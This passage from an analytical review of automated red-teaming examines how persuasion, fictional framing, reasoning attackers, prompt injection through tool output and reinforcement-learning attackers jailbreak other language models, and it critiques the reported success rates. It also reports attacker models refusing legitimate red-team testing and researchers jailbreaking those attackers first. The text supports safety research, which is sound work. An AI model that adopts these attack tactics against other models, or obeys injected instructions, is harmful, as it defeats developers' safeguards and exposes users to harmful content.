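The attacker's messages clearly made a difference. Opus got more than twice as many essays from another Opus as Grok did in the same number of messages, although Grok never declined to make the request. Consistent with this, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* reports that a weaker attacker rarely succeeded with the same instructions as stronger ones, and Panfilov and colleagues found that good attackers tend to score well on social-science questions.

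It is less clear that the attacker's own arguments caused the targets to comply. Nogueira and colleagues emphasise that Opus came up with two kinds of pressure that weren't in its instructions, comparing the target unfavourably with other AI systems and arguing that refusal keeps readers from judging an idea for themselves. But their example of the second comes from Opus pressing Qwen on race and intelligence, which produced no essays in ten conversations. The instructions also included a human-written fallback, which was to recast the essay as the words of a fictional character if the target kept refusing. Opus and Qwen used this reliably, while Grok, the weakest attacker, rarely did. As in PAIR, the fictional framing may have been more effective than argument.

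The experiment also had no comparison without persuasion, such as a user who just repeats the request five times. Nogueira and colleagues say that the models refuse these essays when asked directly, yet Opus as the target wrote one in 17% of its first replies, before the attacker had any refusal to argue with. Across all the pairings, the share of conversations with an essay rose from 6% after the first message to 22% after the second, then levelled off at about 28%. The jump after the second message might have come from a new argument, from the use of fiction or simply from asking again.

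### Mild requests

Creationism, a flat Earth and climate-change denial accounted for 133 of the 155 essays in this experiment. These essays are wrong, but many people wouldn't call them dangerous, and similar ones are easy to find online. Opus often insisted on a note saying that the essay was one-sided, and the judge still counted the essay as a success. Essays against vaccines appeared in 10 conversations out of 90, essays claiming racial differences in intelligence in 11, and Holocaust denial in one. The last two counts are low partly because Qwen, as the attacker, often declined to ask for those essays.

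The requests in Wharton's first experiment were milder still. They asked the model to insult the user, which harms nobody, or asked about lidocaine, an ordinary medicine. The 2026 substances are more serious, but the researchers selected them because the models sometimes answered anyway. The best-controlled evidence for persuasion therefore comes from requests that the target already didn't refuse reliably. Zeng and colleagues tested more dangerous requests, but on much older models and without the controls.

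### Does persuasion explain the success?

A message can appeal to authority but succeed for some other reason. The target may treat the claimed authority as information about the user. Developers want a model to consider who is asking and why, and a doctor who asks about a lethal dose should get a different answer from an anonymous user. If a user falsely claims to be a doctor and the model believes the claim, it is reasoning sensibly from false evidence. This is still social engineering, since impostors deceive people the same way, but training the model to resist social pressure wouldn't fix the weakness, which is that the model can't check the claim.

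The strong results for commitment have another possible explanation. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the preceding text, so a model that has just answered one question may go on to answer similar ones. A person might do so to appear consistent, but this explanation doesn't require the model to have that motive.

Rewording a request can also hide its harm from the target model. Chua and colleagues found that, in small models, PAIR's prompts lower the internal signal of harm, whereas a persona lowers only the signal for refusal. PAIR's prompts therefore look more like disguise, while the persona attack resembles persuading people to do something they know is wrong. The measurements didn't cover Wharton's messages or Nogueira's conversations.

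None of these alternatives easily explains the effect of scarcity. A deadline gives no information about whether a request is safe, doesn't hide the request's purpose and doesn't establish a pattern of answering. Yet it raised compliance from 48% to 77% in Wharton's first experiment and from 54% to 63% in the second. The simplest explanation here is the one Meincke and colleagues propose, that the models learned from human writing to respond to urgency with agreement.

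Persuasion probably has a real but modest effect when the target might have either complied or refused anyway. More generally, the term mostly describes what attacking models' messages look like, rather than why they succeed. Fiction and role play are at least as plausible an explanation for the successes, and repeated attempts explain some of the rest. Researchers could measure persuasion's share by taking messages that worked, deleting only the social appeal, and sending both versions to the target equally often. If the shortened messages worked just as well, teaching models to recognise flattery and false authority would do little to stop the attacks.

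## Reasoning models that attack without supervision

In PAIR, TAP and most of the other attacks so far, people designed a procedure around the attacking model. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, might need much less help of this kind, because it can plan a whole conversation in private and change the plan after each reply.

Thilo Hagendorff, Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver tested whether reasoning models can jailbreak other models without supervision in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They posted the study in August 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. No other team seems to have repeated it yet.

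### Four attackers and nine targets

Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, each a harmful request and general instructions for jailbreaking another model. They then connected each attacker to a target and did not intervene. Each conversation opened with a greeting, and the attacker had ten turns to get the target to fulfill the request. As in Crescendo, the target had the whole conversation in its context.

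The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The 70 requests, which Grok 3 generated and the researchers checked by hand, fell into seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and self-harm. They ranged from mass violence to skills that hobbyists teach openly. Every attacker tried every request on every target, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 attacking messages.

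Three other models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5. They were told to give a 5 only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, a much stricter test than whether the target refused. Two of the judges were also targets, but on a sample of 100 replies the judges' average scores closely matched the researchers' own. The researchers checked only some of the answers for accuracy.

### What the 97% figure counts

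The study's headline result is a success rate of 97.14%. A reader could easily take this for the chance that a reasoning model will jailbreak a given target, but the definition is

success rate = (1/70) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*a, t, k*</sub> [*h*(*i, a, t, k*) = 5].

Here *h* is the harm score of target *t*'s reply to attacker *a* at turn *k* for request *i*. The bracket is 1 if the score is 5 and 0 otherwise. Each request produced 360 replies, from four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, and counts as a success if any reply scored 5. This happened for 68 of the 70 requests.

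The results for single attackers apply the same rule to only the 90 replies that each attacker received per request. The last two columns cover all 6,300 replies that each attacker received.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score (of 70) | Success rate (%) | Average harm score | Refusals (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90.0 | 1.85 | 20 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.1 | 2.19 | 16 |
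| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4 | 1.70 | 13 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.9 | 0.55 | 32 |

The targets differed even more. These are the figures for seven of them, with all four attackers counted together:

| Target | Requests with a top score (of 70) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4 |
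| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 accounts for 63 of the 68 successes. If Claude 4 Sonnet had been the only target, the headline figure for the same four attackers would have been 2.9% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 9.8%). Adding another target can raise the combined figure but can't lower it, however strong that target is.

Top scores were also uncommon among individual replies, ranging by category from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. The success rate can still be 97% because a single top score among 360 replies counts as a success.

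The combined figure is useful for judging the risk from someone who wants harmful instructions and doesn't care which model they come from. That person can go to the weakest model available, and nearly every request got a detailed answer from at least one of these nine models. A developer who wants to know how well its own model would resist these attacks needs the figure for that model, and even that figure combines results from four attackers.

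### Does the reasoning make the difference?

Hagendorff and colleagues also put each request directly to each target, to test whether the conversations had caused the harmful answers. The average harm score was below 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most answers with the top harm score, to 3 of the 70 requests, compared with 63 under attack. The comparison isn't quite even, because each target received one direct message per request but 40 from the attackers. Repeating the same message would have achieved little, since the researchers had turned off the randomness in the models' word choice, but 40 differently worded requests might have drawn out more harmful answers than one.

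The journal version adds a second control that addresses this problem. It uses DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker, with the same instructions and ten turns. On a random subset of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies scored 5, so the instructions and the number of messages weren't enough to produce the main result. V3 is a good comparison for DeepSeek-R1 because the two share a base model and differ mainly in R1's training to reason. The average harm score was 0.89 with V3 as the attacker and 1.85 with R1.

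Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to high success rates, but they tested only one non-reasoning attacker, which is too few to establish this. In their own results, the reasoning model Qwen3 235B also averaged 0.55, lower than V3. Reasoning probably helped R1, but it doesn't make every model a good attacker.

### How much the instructions contributed

The word "autonomous" in the title means that nobody steered the conversations, not that the attackers worked out for themselves how to jailbreak a model. Their instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing, suggested persuasive tactics and explained how to handle refusals. When the researchers replaced these instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker didn't appear able to succeed.

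The attackers mostly used the tactics they had been told about, and the paper finds little creativity beyond those. Flattery or friendliness appeared in 85% of their messages, an educational or research purpose in 69%, and a hypothetical situation in 66%. About 44% of the messages contained dense technical language, which earlier research had linked to successful jailbreaks, but the attackers seem to have used it by accident. These percentages don't measure how well each tactic worked.

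Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models turn jailbreaking into a cheap activity open to non-experts. Their result for brief instructions suggests that somebody still has to supply the expertise, but only once, because the same instructions served for all four attackers, all nine targets and all 70 requests. Each further attempt then costs only as much as running two models.

### How attackers lose their way

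Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it often listed the questions it was going to ask or explained its strategy, despite instructions not to, so the target could recognise the attack. In some conversations it also confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak, which moved the discussion to safe topics.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop too soon. R1 sometimes recognised that it had jailbroken the target, objected on ethical grounds and withdrew. At other times it summarised the target's answers and asked nothing new. Gemini often thanked the target and stopped asking questions, apparently treating the information as sufficient. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and practical examples, which helps explain why it had the highest average harm score even though R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. The researchers think stopping early often kept replies from reaching the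 top score. The success rates may therefore understate what R1 and Gemini could have obtained.

Attackers can also drift away from the task before they achieve anything. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues observed this in early runs of ADVERSA, using a version of Llama 3.1 that they had trained to attack. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to imitate the target's helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights and no longer asking for anything harmful. The researchers attribute the drift to the attacker's training on single messages. In a long conversation, more and more of what the attacker reads is the target's polite text, and the attacker tends to continue in that style.

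Hagendorff and colleagues cut the main experiment to ten turns and instructed the attacker to stay on task, but persistence within a conversation achieved little. Three of the four jailbreaks came on the first message and the other on the second. In the remaining conversations, the targets had settled into refusing by the later turns. The researchers also tried longer conversations and found no improvement.

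### Planning, failing and trying again

Starting a new conversation while remembering the old ones may work better. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) gave attackers a three-stage routine. The attacker plans an approach, talks to the target, and then uses a separate judge's verdict to review what went wrong. The attacker keeps a record of its earlier failures when it tries again, while the target starts afresh.

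The first version of the study, from February 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as attackers. Scale AI, the data and testing company that employs the researchers, reports success rates of 93% and 91% against GPT-4o on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. All three models date from 2024, so these rates can't be taken as estimates for current models.

A revised version added newer attackers, several of them reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 97.5% success rate against GPT-4o, about the same as expert human red teamers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target. The best of the attackers against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, fewer than the best existing attack of another kind.

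These attackers could hold up to 90 conversations about a single request. They had up to ten using their own strategies and, if those failed, up to ten more with each of eight strategies written by experienced human red teamers. The human strategies helped most against the harder target. They also made strong attackers of models that don't reason, which were good at carrying out plans devised by others. So reasoning may help partly by letting a model come up with a plan, which people can also supply.

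The timing of the successes is some evidence that attackers learn from refusals. Kritz and colleagues report that no attacker found an approach that worked on GPT-4o in its first conversation, and that reasoning models then improved faster than the others. Independent attempts wouldn't produce that pattern, so it is better evidence of learning than anything from PAIR's smaller attackers. But the study didn't test attackers that had no record of their failures, and the attackers may have learned more from the judge's comments than from the target's replies.

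The attackers did need other models to judge whether they had succeeded. In early runs, they evaluated their own conversations and reported many false successes. Kritz and colleagues gave that task to GPT-4o, then had o3 recheck the apparent successes using instructions that no attacker could see. An attacker working alone might therefore count a useless answer as a jailbreak and stop.

### Alignment regression

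Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models get better at reasoning and strategy, they also get better at undermining the safety training of other models, which they call alignment regression. Each new generation could then make AI as a whole less safe, even if developers train it more carefully than the last.

The name is slightly misleading, since the target's training doesn't get any worse. It refuses what it always refused, but faces a better opponent. The claim also combines two predictions that need different evidence. Let *r*(*a*, *t*) be the success rate of attackers from generation *a* against targets from generation *t*. The weaker prediction is

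*r*(*g* + 1, *g*) > *r*(*g*, *g*),

which means that new attackers beat old targets more often than the old attackers did. This is quite likely, but the harm is limited if users move to newer models. It matters most for open-weight models, which stay in circulation after their developers have replaced them. The stronger prediction is

*r*(*g* + 1, *g* + 1) > *r*(*g*, *g*),

which means that attackers gain ground even against targets of their own generation. Only this would support the paper's warning that the security of the whole ecosystem could decline.

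The experiment tested neither prediction, because it didn't compare generations. All four attackers were in use at the same time and came from different companies. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, one pair of models from one developer. Age explains little about how well the targets resisted attacks. Llama 3.1, from 2024, did about as well as o4-mini, from 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B all came out in April or May 2025, yet the attackers succeeded on 3% of requests to Claude 4 Sonnet and 71% to each of the other two. The way a developer trained its model seems to have mattered much more than the model's age.

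Kritz and colleagues provide better evidence for the stronger prediction, although they weren't testing it. They had models attack copies of themselves on 50 requests, mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. Over 12 months of releases, the success rate rose by 28% for Anthropic's models and by 66% for both Google's and OpenAI's. Because each attacker and its target were the same model, the rise means that attacks were improving faster than defenses. But the models in each series differed in size and purpose as well as in age, and the series ended in spring 2025.

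The evidence since then is mixed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) re-ran 30 published attacks on ten models under the same conditions. Against GPT-5.1 their average success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, and TAP, which had jailbroken GPT-4 on most requests in 2023, failed completely. Developers can evidently block an older attack while others still work. Because the paper tested only existing attacks, its results don't show how much a newer attacking model would have raised the success rates. Nogueira and colleagues did use recent attackers, but most of the essays they obtained were on fairly mild topics. Alignment regression is a reasonable worry, but with only one year of supporting data it is not yet an established trend.

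### When the attacker refuses

Both predictions also assume that the more capable model will agree to attack. Safety training may teach a model to refuse to write jailbreaks, and Chao and colleagues suspected that this training was why GPT-3.5 did poorly as PAIR's attacker. In preliminary tests for ADVERSA, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. A later version of the paper gives the same figure for off-the-shelf models in general, but the original names only GPT-4.

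Kritz and colleagues found that most capable closed models refused to help with jailbreaking, so they had to jailbreak their attackers first. The approach they had developed on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on 10 of 12 other models. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing. DeepSeek-R1 mistakenly concluded that it was supposed to carry out the harmful request itself, and declined. R1 succeeded on more requests than any other attacker in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, so this confusion must depend partly on the instructions.

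Attacking models sometimes refuse only after the target has produced the harmful text, which is too late to protect anyone. In the experiments by Kritz and colleagues, o3 also refused, but mostly after the target had replied, much as R1 withdrew once its jailbreak had worked.

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models with safety training refuse to act as attackers, so researchers depend on whichever capable model happens to comply. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode says that the model behind a red teaming agent sometimes treats legitimate testing as harmful and refuses, particularly on subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. For that reason, Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. Dreadnode's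 agent chooses and runs attacks after an operator describes a goal in plain language, and in one test it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours.

Refusals vary with the task as well as the model. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote working versions of an attack and never refused.

When an attacker model refuses to write an attack, the target can appear to have resisted one, which can distort the measurement. ADVERSA's attacker refused three times despite its special training, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues suggest that Gemini's wording may have triggered what remained of the attacker's own safety training. They warn that Gemini's results aren't comparable with those of the other two targets, but only 3 of 41 turns were lost, and the two affected conversations still contained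 eight and nine real attacks.

Bias in the choice of attackers is probably more important. Researchers tend to pick models that will carry out the attacks, and these aren't always the most capable. Hagendorff and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 for their second control partly because its weak safety training made refusals unlikely. Published success rates may therefore be a poor guide to what the strongest models could do if they didn't refuse.

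The most compliant capable model limits how well such refusals protect against misuse, because a criminal can switch to it when another model refuses. A criminal can also download an open-weight model and train the refusals out. A company testing its own product can switch too, as Dreadnode did, but it may then be testing against a weaker attacker than the one it has reason to fear. Rahman and colleagues propose controlled facilities where approved researchers could use frontier models for this work, which would avoid both the refusals and the wide release of attack tools. Without such facilities, refusals mainly restrict attackers to less capable models, and how much safety that adds depends on how badly a weaker model does when attacking a stronger one.

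## How far the stronger model wins

In the study that tested PAIR's judges, Panfilov and colleagues also measured how well attackers do against targets stronger and weaker than themselves. They ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, covering 29 targets. The attackers used four published methods, including PAIR, TAP and the persuasive rewriting of Zeng and colleagues, and had up to 25 attempts at each request. The researchers had removed the attackers' safety training, so the results show how well a model attacks once it no longer refuses to.

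*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) found that more capable models were better attackers, and that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The first version of the paper called this pattern a law. The February 2026 revision calls it a trend, which is a better word because the pattern has known exceptions.

### The capability gap

The study measures a model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from law and psychology to physics. Subtracting one score from another would be a poor way to compare two models. A model that improves from 50% to 52% still makes nearly as many mistakes as before, while one that improves from 96% to 98% makes half as many. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score *x*, written as a fraction, with the logit function:

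logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

This is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.9 about 2.2, and a score of 0.98 about 3.9. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, then

capability gap = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*).

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each target, and the median fit is

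logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where success is the share of requests on which the attack works within its 25 attempts. Three cases show what this means in practice:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5 |
| Same as target | Same as attacker | 0 | 31 |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 80 |

An attacker therefore must score higher than its target to have an even chance of success. The formula gives 50% when the gap is about 0.46 in log-odds, which means a score of 0.79 against a target at 0.70, or 0.90 against a target at 0.85.

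These predictions apply only to the study's budget of 25 attempts, because the capability formula doesn't account for the number of attempts. Under the formula for repeated attempts, a 5% chance of success within 25 attempts could rise to as much as 40% within 250, so a weak attacker can make up for part of its disadvantage by trying more often.

### People against stronger models

The curve leads Panfilov and colleagues to forecast that human red teamers may become ineffective. People don't improve from one model release to the next, so as targets get better the gap turns against the people attacking them. The forecast gives people an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, and at that score the formula predicts the following:

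| Target's score | Predicted success for people (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.85 | 49 |
| 0.898 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 11 |
| 0.98 | 2 |

The forecast puts a human score into a formula fitted only to models attacking models. The score is also questionable, because a specialist might get 90% in one subject but hardly anybody would in all 14. If a more realistic score for one person is 0.60, the formula predicts 4% success against a target that scores 0.85. That low figure may only show that exam results are a bad measure of red teamers, who need to know how models go wrong more than they need to know law and physics.

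Some recent evidence is consistent with the forecast, though it concerns prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that attacks written by people in a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these were old attacks replayed on new models, and people who could experiment on the new models would presumably do better.

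Human attackers can also become more capable by directing an attacking model and combining its abilities with their own, so the forecast applies best to people working by hand. Developers have reason to add automated testing, but the forecast is weak grounds for them to stop employing human testers.

A released model keeps its score while the open-weight models available to attack it improve, so by the same arithmetic, attacks on it should succeed more often over time. Against a target at 0.80, an attacker at 0.70 would succeed on about 15% of requests and one at 0.90 on about 65%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that better open-weight models increase the risk to existing systems. The curve supports fairly well the weaker of the two predictions in "alignment regression", that new attackers beat old targets more often than old attackers did.

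### Social science and attacking skill

An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its social-science scores on MMLU-Pro than with its STEM scores. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a reason for developers to measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate.

The correlation doesn't show that knowledge of people causes an attacker's success. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so the test can't easily isolate one ability. Multiple-choice psychology questions also test whether a model knows the research, which is different from being able to manipulate people. Developers train some models heavily on mathematics, which could raise their technical scores without making them better at writing messages. Technical scores would then be a noisier measure of the general ability an attacker needs, which could explain the difference between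 subjects.

Success at prompt injection also goes with skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kurakin and colleagues compared five models' success as attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of that skill. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the comparison, had by far the highest score (87%) and was the best attacker. The other four ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, but they differed little as attackers. With only five models, the comparison mostly shows that the strongest one was best at both.

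The DeepMind researchers also read the attackers' work to see what set Argon apart. It focused on promising approaches sooner, made the unwanted action look more like part of the user's task, and worded its messages to arouse less suspicion. The first is skill at managing a search, while the last two resemble social skill. To test whether persuasive ability itself matters, researchers could train a model to persuade without raising its other scores, then check whether it became a better attacker.

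### Does capability protect the target?

The formula gives the target's score the same weight as the attacker's, but the evidence for the attacker's effect is better. Each fit keeps the target the same, so the slope of 1.73 comes entirely from changing the attacker. The evidence for the effect of the target's ability comes from comparing 29 targets, which differ in developer, age and safety training as well as in score.

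The clearest exceptions are early Llama models, some of which resisted attackers much more capable than themselves. PAIR's success rate was 48% on GPT-4 but 4% on Llama 2, a far less capable model. A formula that gave both targets the same constant would predict a higher rate on Llama 2. Meta's extensive safety training is the most likely reason for Llama 2's resistance.

General ability may help a target recognise a disguised harmful request, such as a story about a chemistry teacher that is really a request for a recipe. But it can also make a target more vulnerable, as when GPT-4 answered harmful encoded requests that GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read. The overall trend may partly reflect safety training, since developers tend to put more effort into it for their newest and most capable models. If so, a developer that made a model more capable without that effort would get less protection than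 the trend predicts.

According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, earlier research leaves it uncertain whether bigger models are safer. Larger image-recognition models withstand attacks better, but in reinforcement learning even superhuman systems have remained vulnerable. The closest precedent the paper finds for language models is Ganguli and colleagues' study of human red teaming, which covered only three model sizes.

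MMLU-Pro also measures the newest models less reliably than older ones. At high scores, a small difference in marks is a large difference in logits. The step from 0.96 to 0.98 is nine times as large in logits as the step from 0.50 to 0.52, and according to the formula it would cut an attacker's odds of success by more than two thirds. Yet a two-point difference can depend on a few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key. As models near the top of the scale, the measured gap between them will increasingly reflect these flaws in the test.

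### Newer attackers and targets

Kurakin and colleagues partly tested the trend on models from 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools to do something for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker could add text to one tool's output. It succeeded if the target then did something unrelated that the user hadn't asked for, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A group of agents running on the same attacking model worked on each scenario, sharing notes and their best attempts.

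The actions were mostly harmless, so the targets' refusal training hardly came into play, and the success rates can't be compared directly with the rates from the curve. But the experiment does compare attackers and targets of different strength under equal conditions. These are the success rates within 150 attempts, in per cent:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
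|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

The strongest attacker did best against every target, and the three weaker ones failed against Argon. Some of the numbers also fit the curve. If its slope is the same for all targets, replacing one attacker with a particular stronger one should multiply the odds of success by the same factor against each target. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Argon multiplied the odds by about 5.2 against both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by about 4.0 against Gemini 3.6 Flash, though these factors are rough because each pairing had 100 scenarios. But the three Flash attackers hardly differed from one another,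 although Kurakin and colleagues chose them as a series of increasing ability.

The targets fit the curve much less well. When a Gemini model attacks itself, the gap is zero, so the curve predicts the same success rate for each model, but the actual rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are open-weight models with high scores on standard benchmarks, yet even the weakest attacker succeeded against them more than 90% of the time. Their developers evidently trained them to resist this sort of attack much less well than Google trained its recent models. The choice of target affected these results far more than the choice of attacker.

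More attempts narrowed the relative differences, as expected. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, Argon's success rate rose from 13% to 34% against itself and from 66% to 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For jailbreaks, the closest recent test is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Its attackers were mid-sized open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed, and its targets were three of Anthropic's leading models, so the gap was probably large and negative. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the two attacks that the institute ran on all three targets:

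| Target | TAP | One persuasive rewrite | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

Success rates of a few per cent are about what the curve predicts for a weak attacker. By the formula, a success rate of 5.8% corresponds to a gap of roughly −1.2, for example between an attacker at 0.70 and a target at 0.88. The match is approximate because the two studies used different budgets and judges.

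The order of the targets is harder to explain if capability protects them. The success rate was highest against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. But the institute had also changed its attacker, from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to a newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion. According to the formula, this change could explain the whole increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 if the two targets were equally capable and the new attacker scored about 0.82 where the old one scored 0.70, which is a large but possible improvement.

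A better attacker should have helped with every method and type of request, though, and the changes were very uneven. The odds of success rose about 20-fold for persuasive rewriting but less than twofold for TAP. On requests involving child safety, TAP's success rate fell by nearly half. Fable 5.1 itself must therefore differ from Fable 5 in what it resists. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 is less certain, because Opus did worse when the institute required only one or two of its five judges, instead of four, to call a reply a jailbreak.

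Much of Fable 5's apparent strength against TAP came from returning no text. It did so in 44% of attempts across the two attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that returned some text, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The study treats the empty replies as the model's choice not to engage, but a filter outside the model could also produce them. Either way, they result from how Anthropic set up the system, and an MMLU-Pro score can't predict them.

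The newer results support the claim that a more capable attacker is more dangerous to a given target. They give weaker support to the claim that a more capable target is safer, so a developer has to test whether it is.

### Attackers that outperform their scores

An attacker's success also depends on what it can remember. Kurakin and colleagues tested a system that could keep a collection of strategies from one scenario to the next, each with examples that had worked. In one condition the collection stayed empty. In another, the attacker received strategies prepared in earlier runs on an older Gemini model. In the third, it started with nothing but added a strategy whenever an attack succeeded in a new way. The success rates against Gemini 3.8 Flash, again within 150 attempts and in per cent, were:

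| Stored strategies | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 65 |
| Prepared in advance | 27 | 66 |
| Collected during the test | 39 | 95 |

The prepared strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed Argon's, apparently because Argon could find equally good ones alone. Both attackers gained most from their own collections of strategies. Neither model's general ability changed between conditions, so a formula based only on benchmark scores would have predicted the same result in all three rows. These attackers learned from successes rather than refusals. A developer who tests each request separately would miss the gains from that learning.

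The curve describes general-purpose models working from instructions, and specialised training can produce a larger departure from it. The superhuman systems that *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* mentions include programs that play Go. In 2023, researchers trained an opponent that reliably beat one of the best Go programs by exploiting a blind spot, although the opponent was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. A language model might likewise learn one target's weaknesses without getting better at law or physics.

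Kurakin and colleagues describe prompt-injection research that used reinforcement learning to train small models to attack larger ones. One such attacker succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were then among the strongest models available, and OpenAI has since built a similar attacker called GPT-Red. The training requires only knowing whether each attempt succeeded, so it works on targets whose weights are secret. Its usual drawback is that the attacker settles on a narrow range of messages. As long as those messages still work, the attacker's MMLU-Pro score is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

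## Models trained to attack other models

Most of the attackers described so far were general-purpose models following instructions, but researchers can also train a model to attack. They let it send many messages, score the results, and change its weights so that it writes more messages like the successful ones. This is reinforcement learning, which developers also use to teach models to refuse, but here the attacker is rewarded for messages that make the target fail. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind trained an attacker this way in 2022, and 78% of its questions ended up containing the same word. Much of the work since then has tried to prevent this kind of repetition.

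### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The attacker writes a batch of messages, the target answers them, and a judge gives each answer a reward *R*, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training makes messages that earned more than the average more likely, and the others less likely. Over many batches, it moves the attacker's weights *θ* towards the highest value of

*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*],

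the average reward of the messages the attacker writes.

Variety doesn't enter into that average. Suppose an attacker knows two tricks, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. If it uses the first with probability *u*, its average reward is

0.6*u* + 0.5(1 − *u*) = 0.5 + 0.1*u*,

which is highest when *u* = 1. Training therefore pushes it to drop the second trick, although that trick exposes a real weakness. A developer who wants examples to train on then gets the same attack thousands of times.

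Training can also stall at the start if the target refuses everything, because every message then gets a reward of zero. No message scores above the average, so the attacker has nothing to learn from.

### Rewarding variety

In 2024 OpenAI described both ways in which automated attackers tended to fail. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), they either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get variety and success together. They first used a language model to produce thousands of separate goals, each with its own test of success. Then they trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal, with the reward

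*R* = *R*<sub>success</sub> × *R*<sub>example</sub> × *R*<sub>variety</sub> × *R*<sub>length</sub>.

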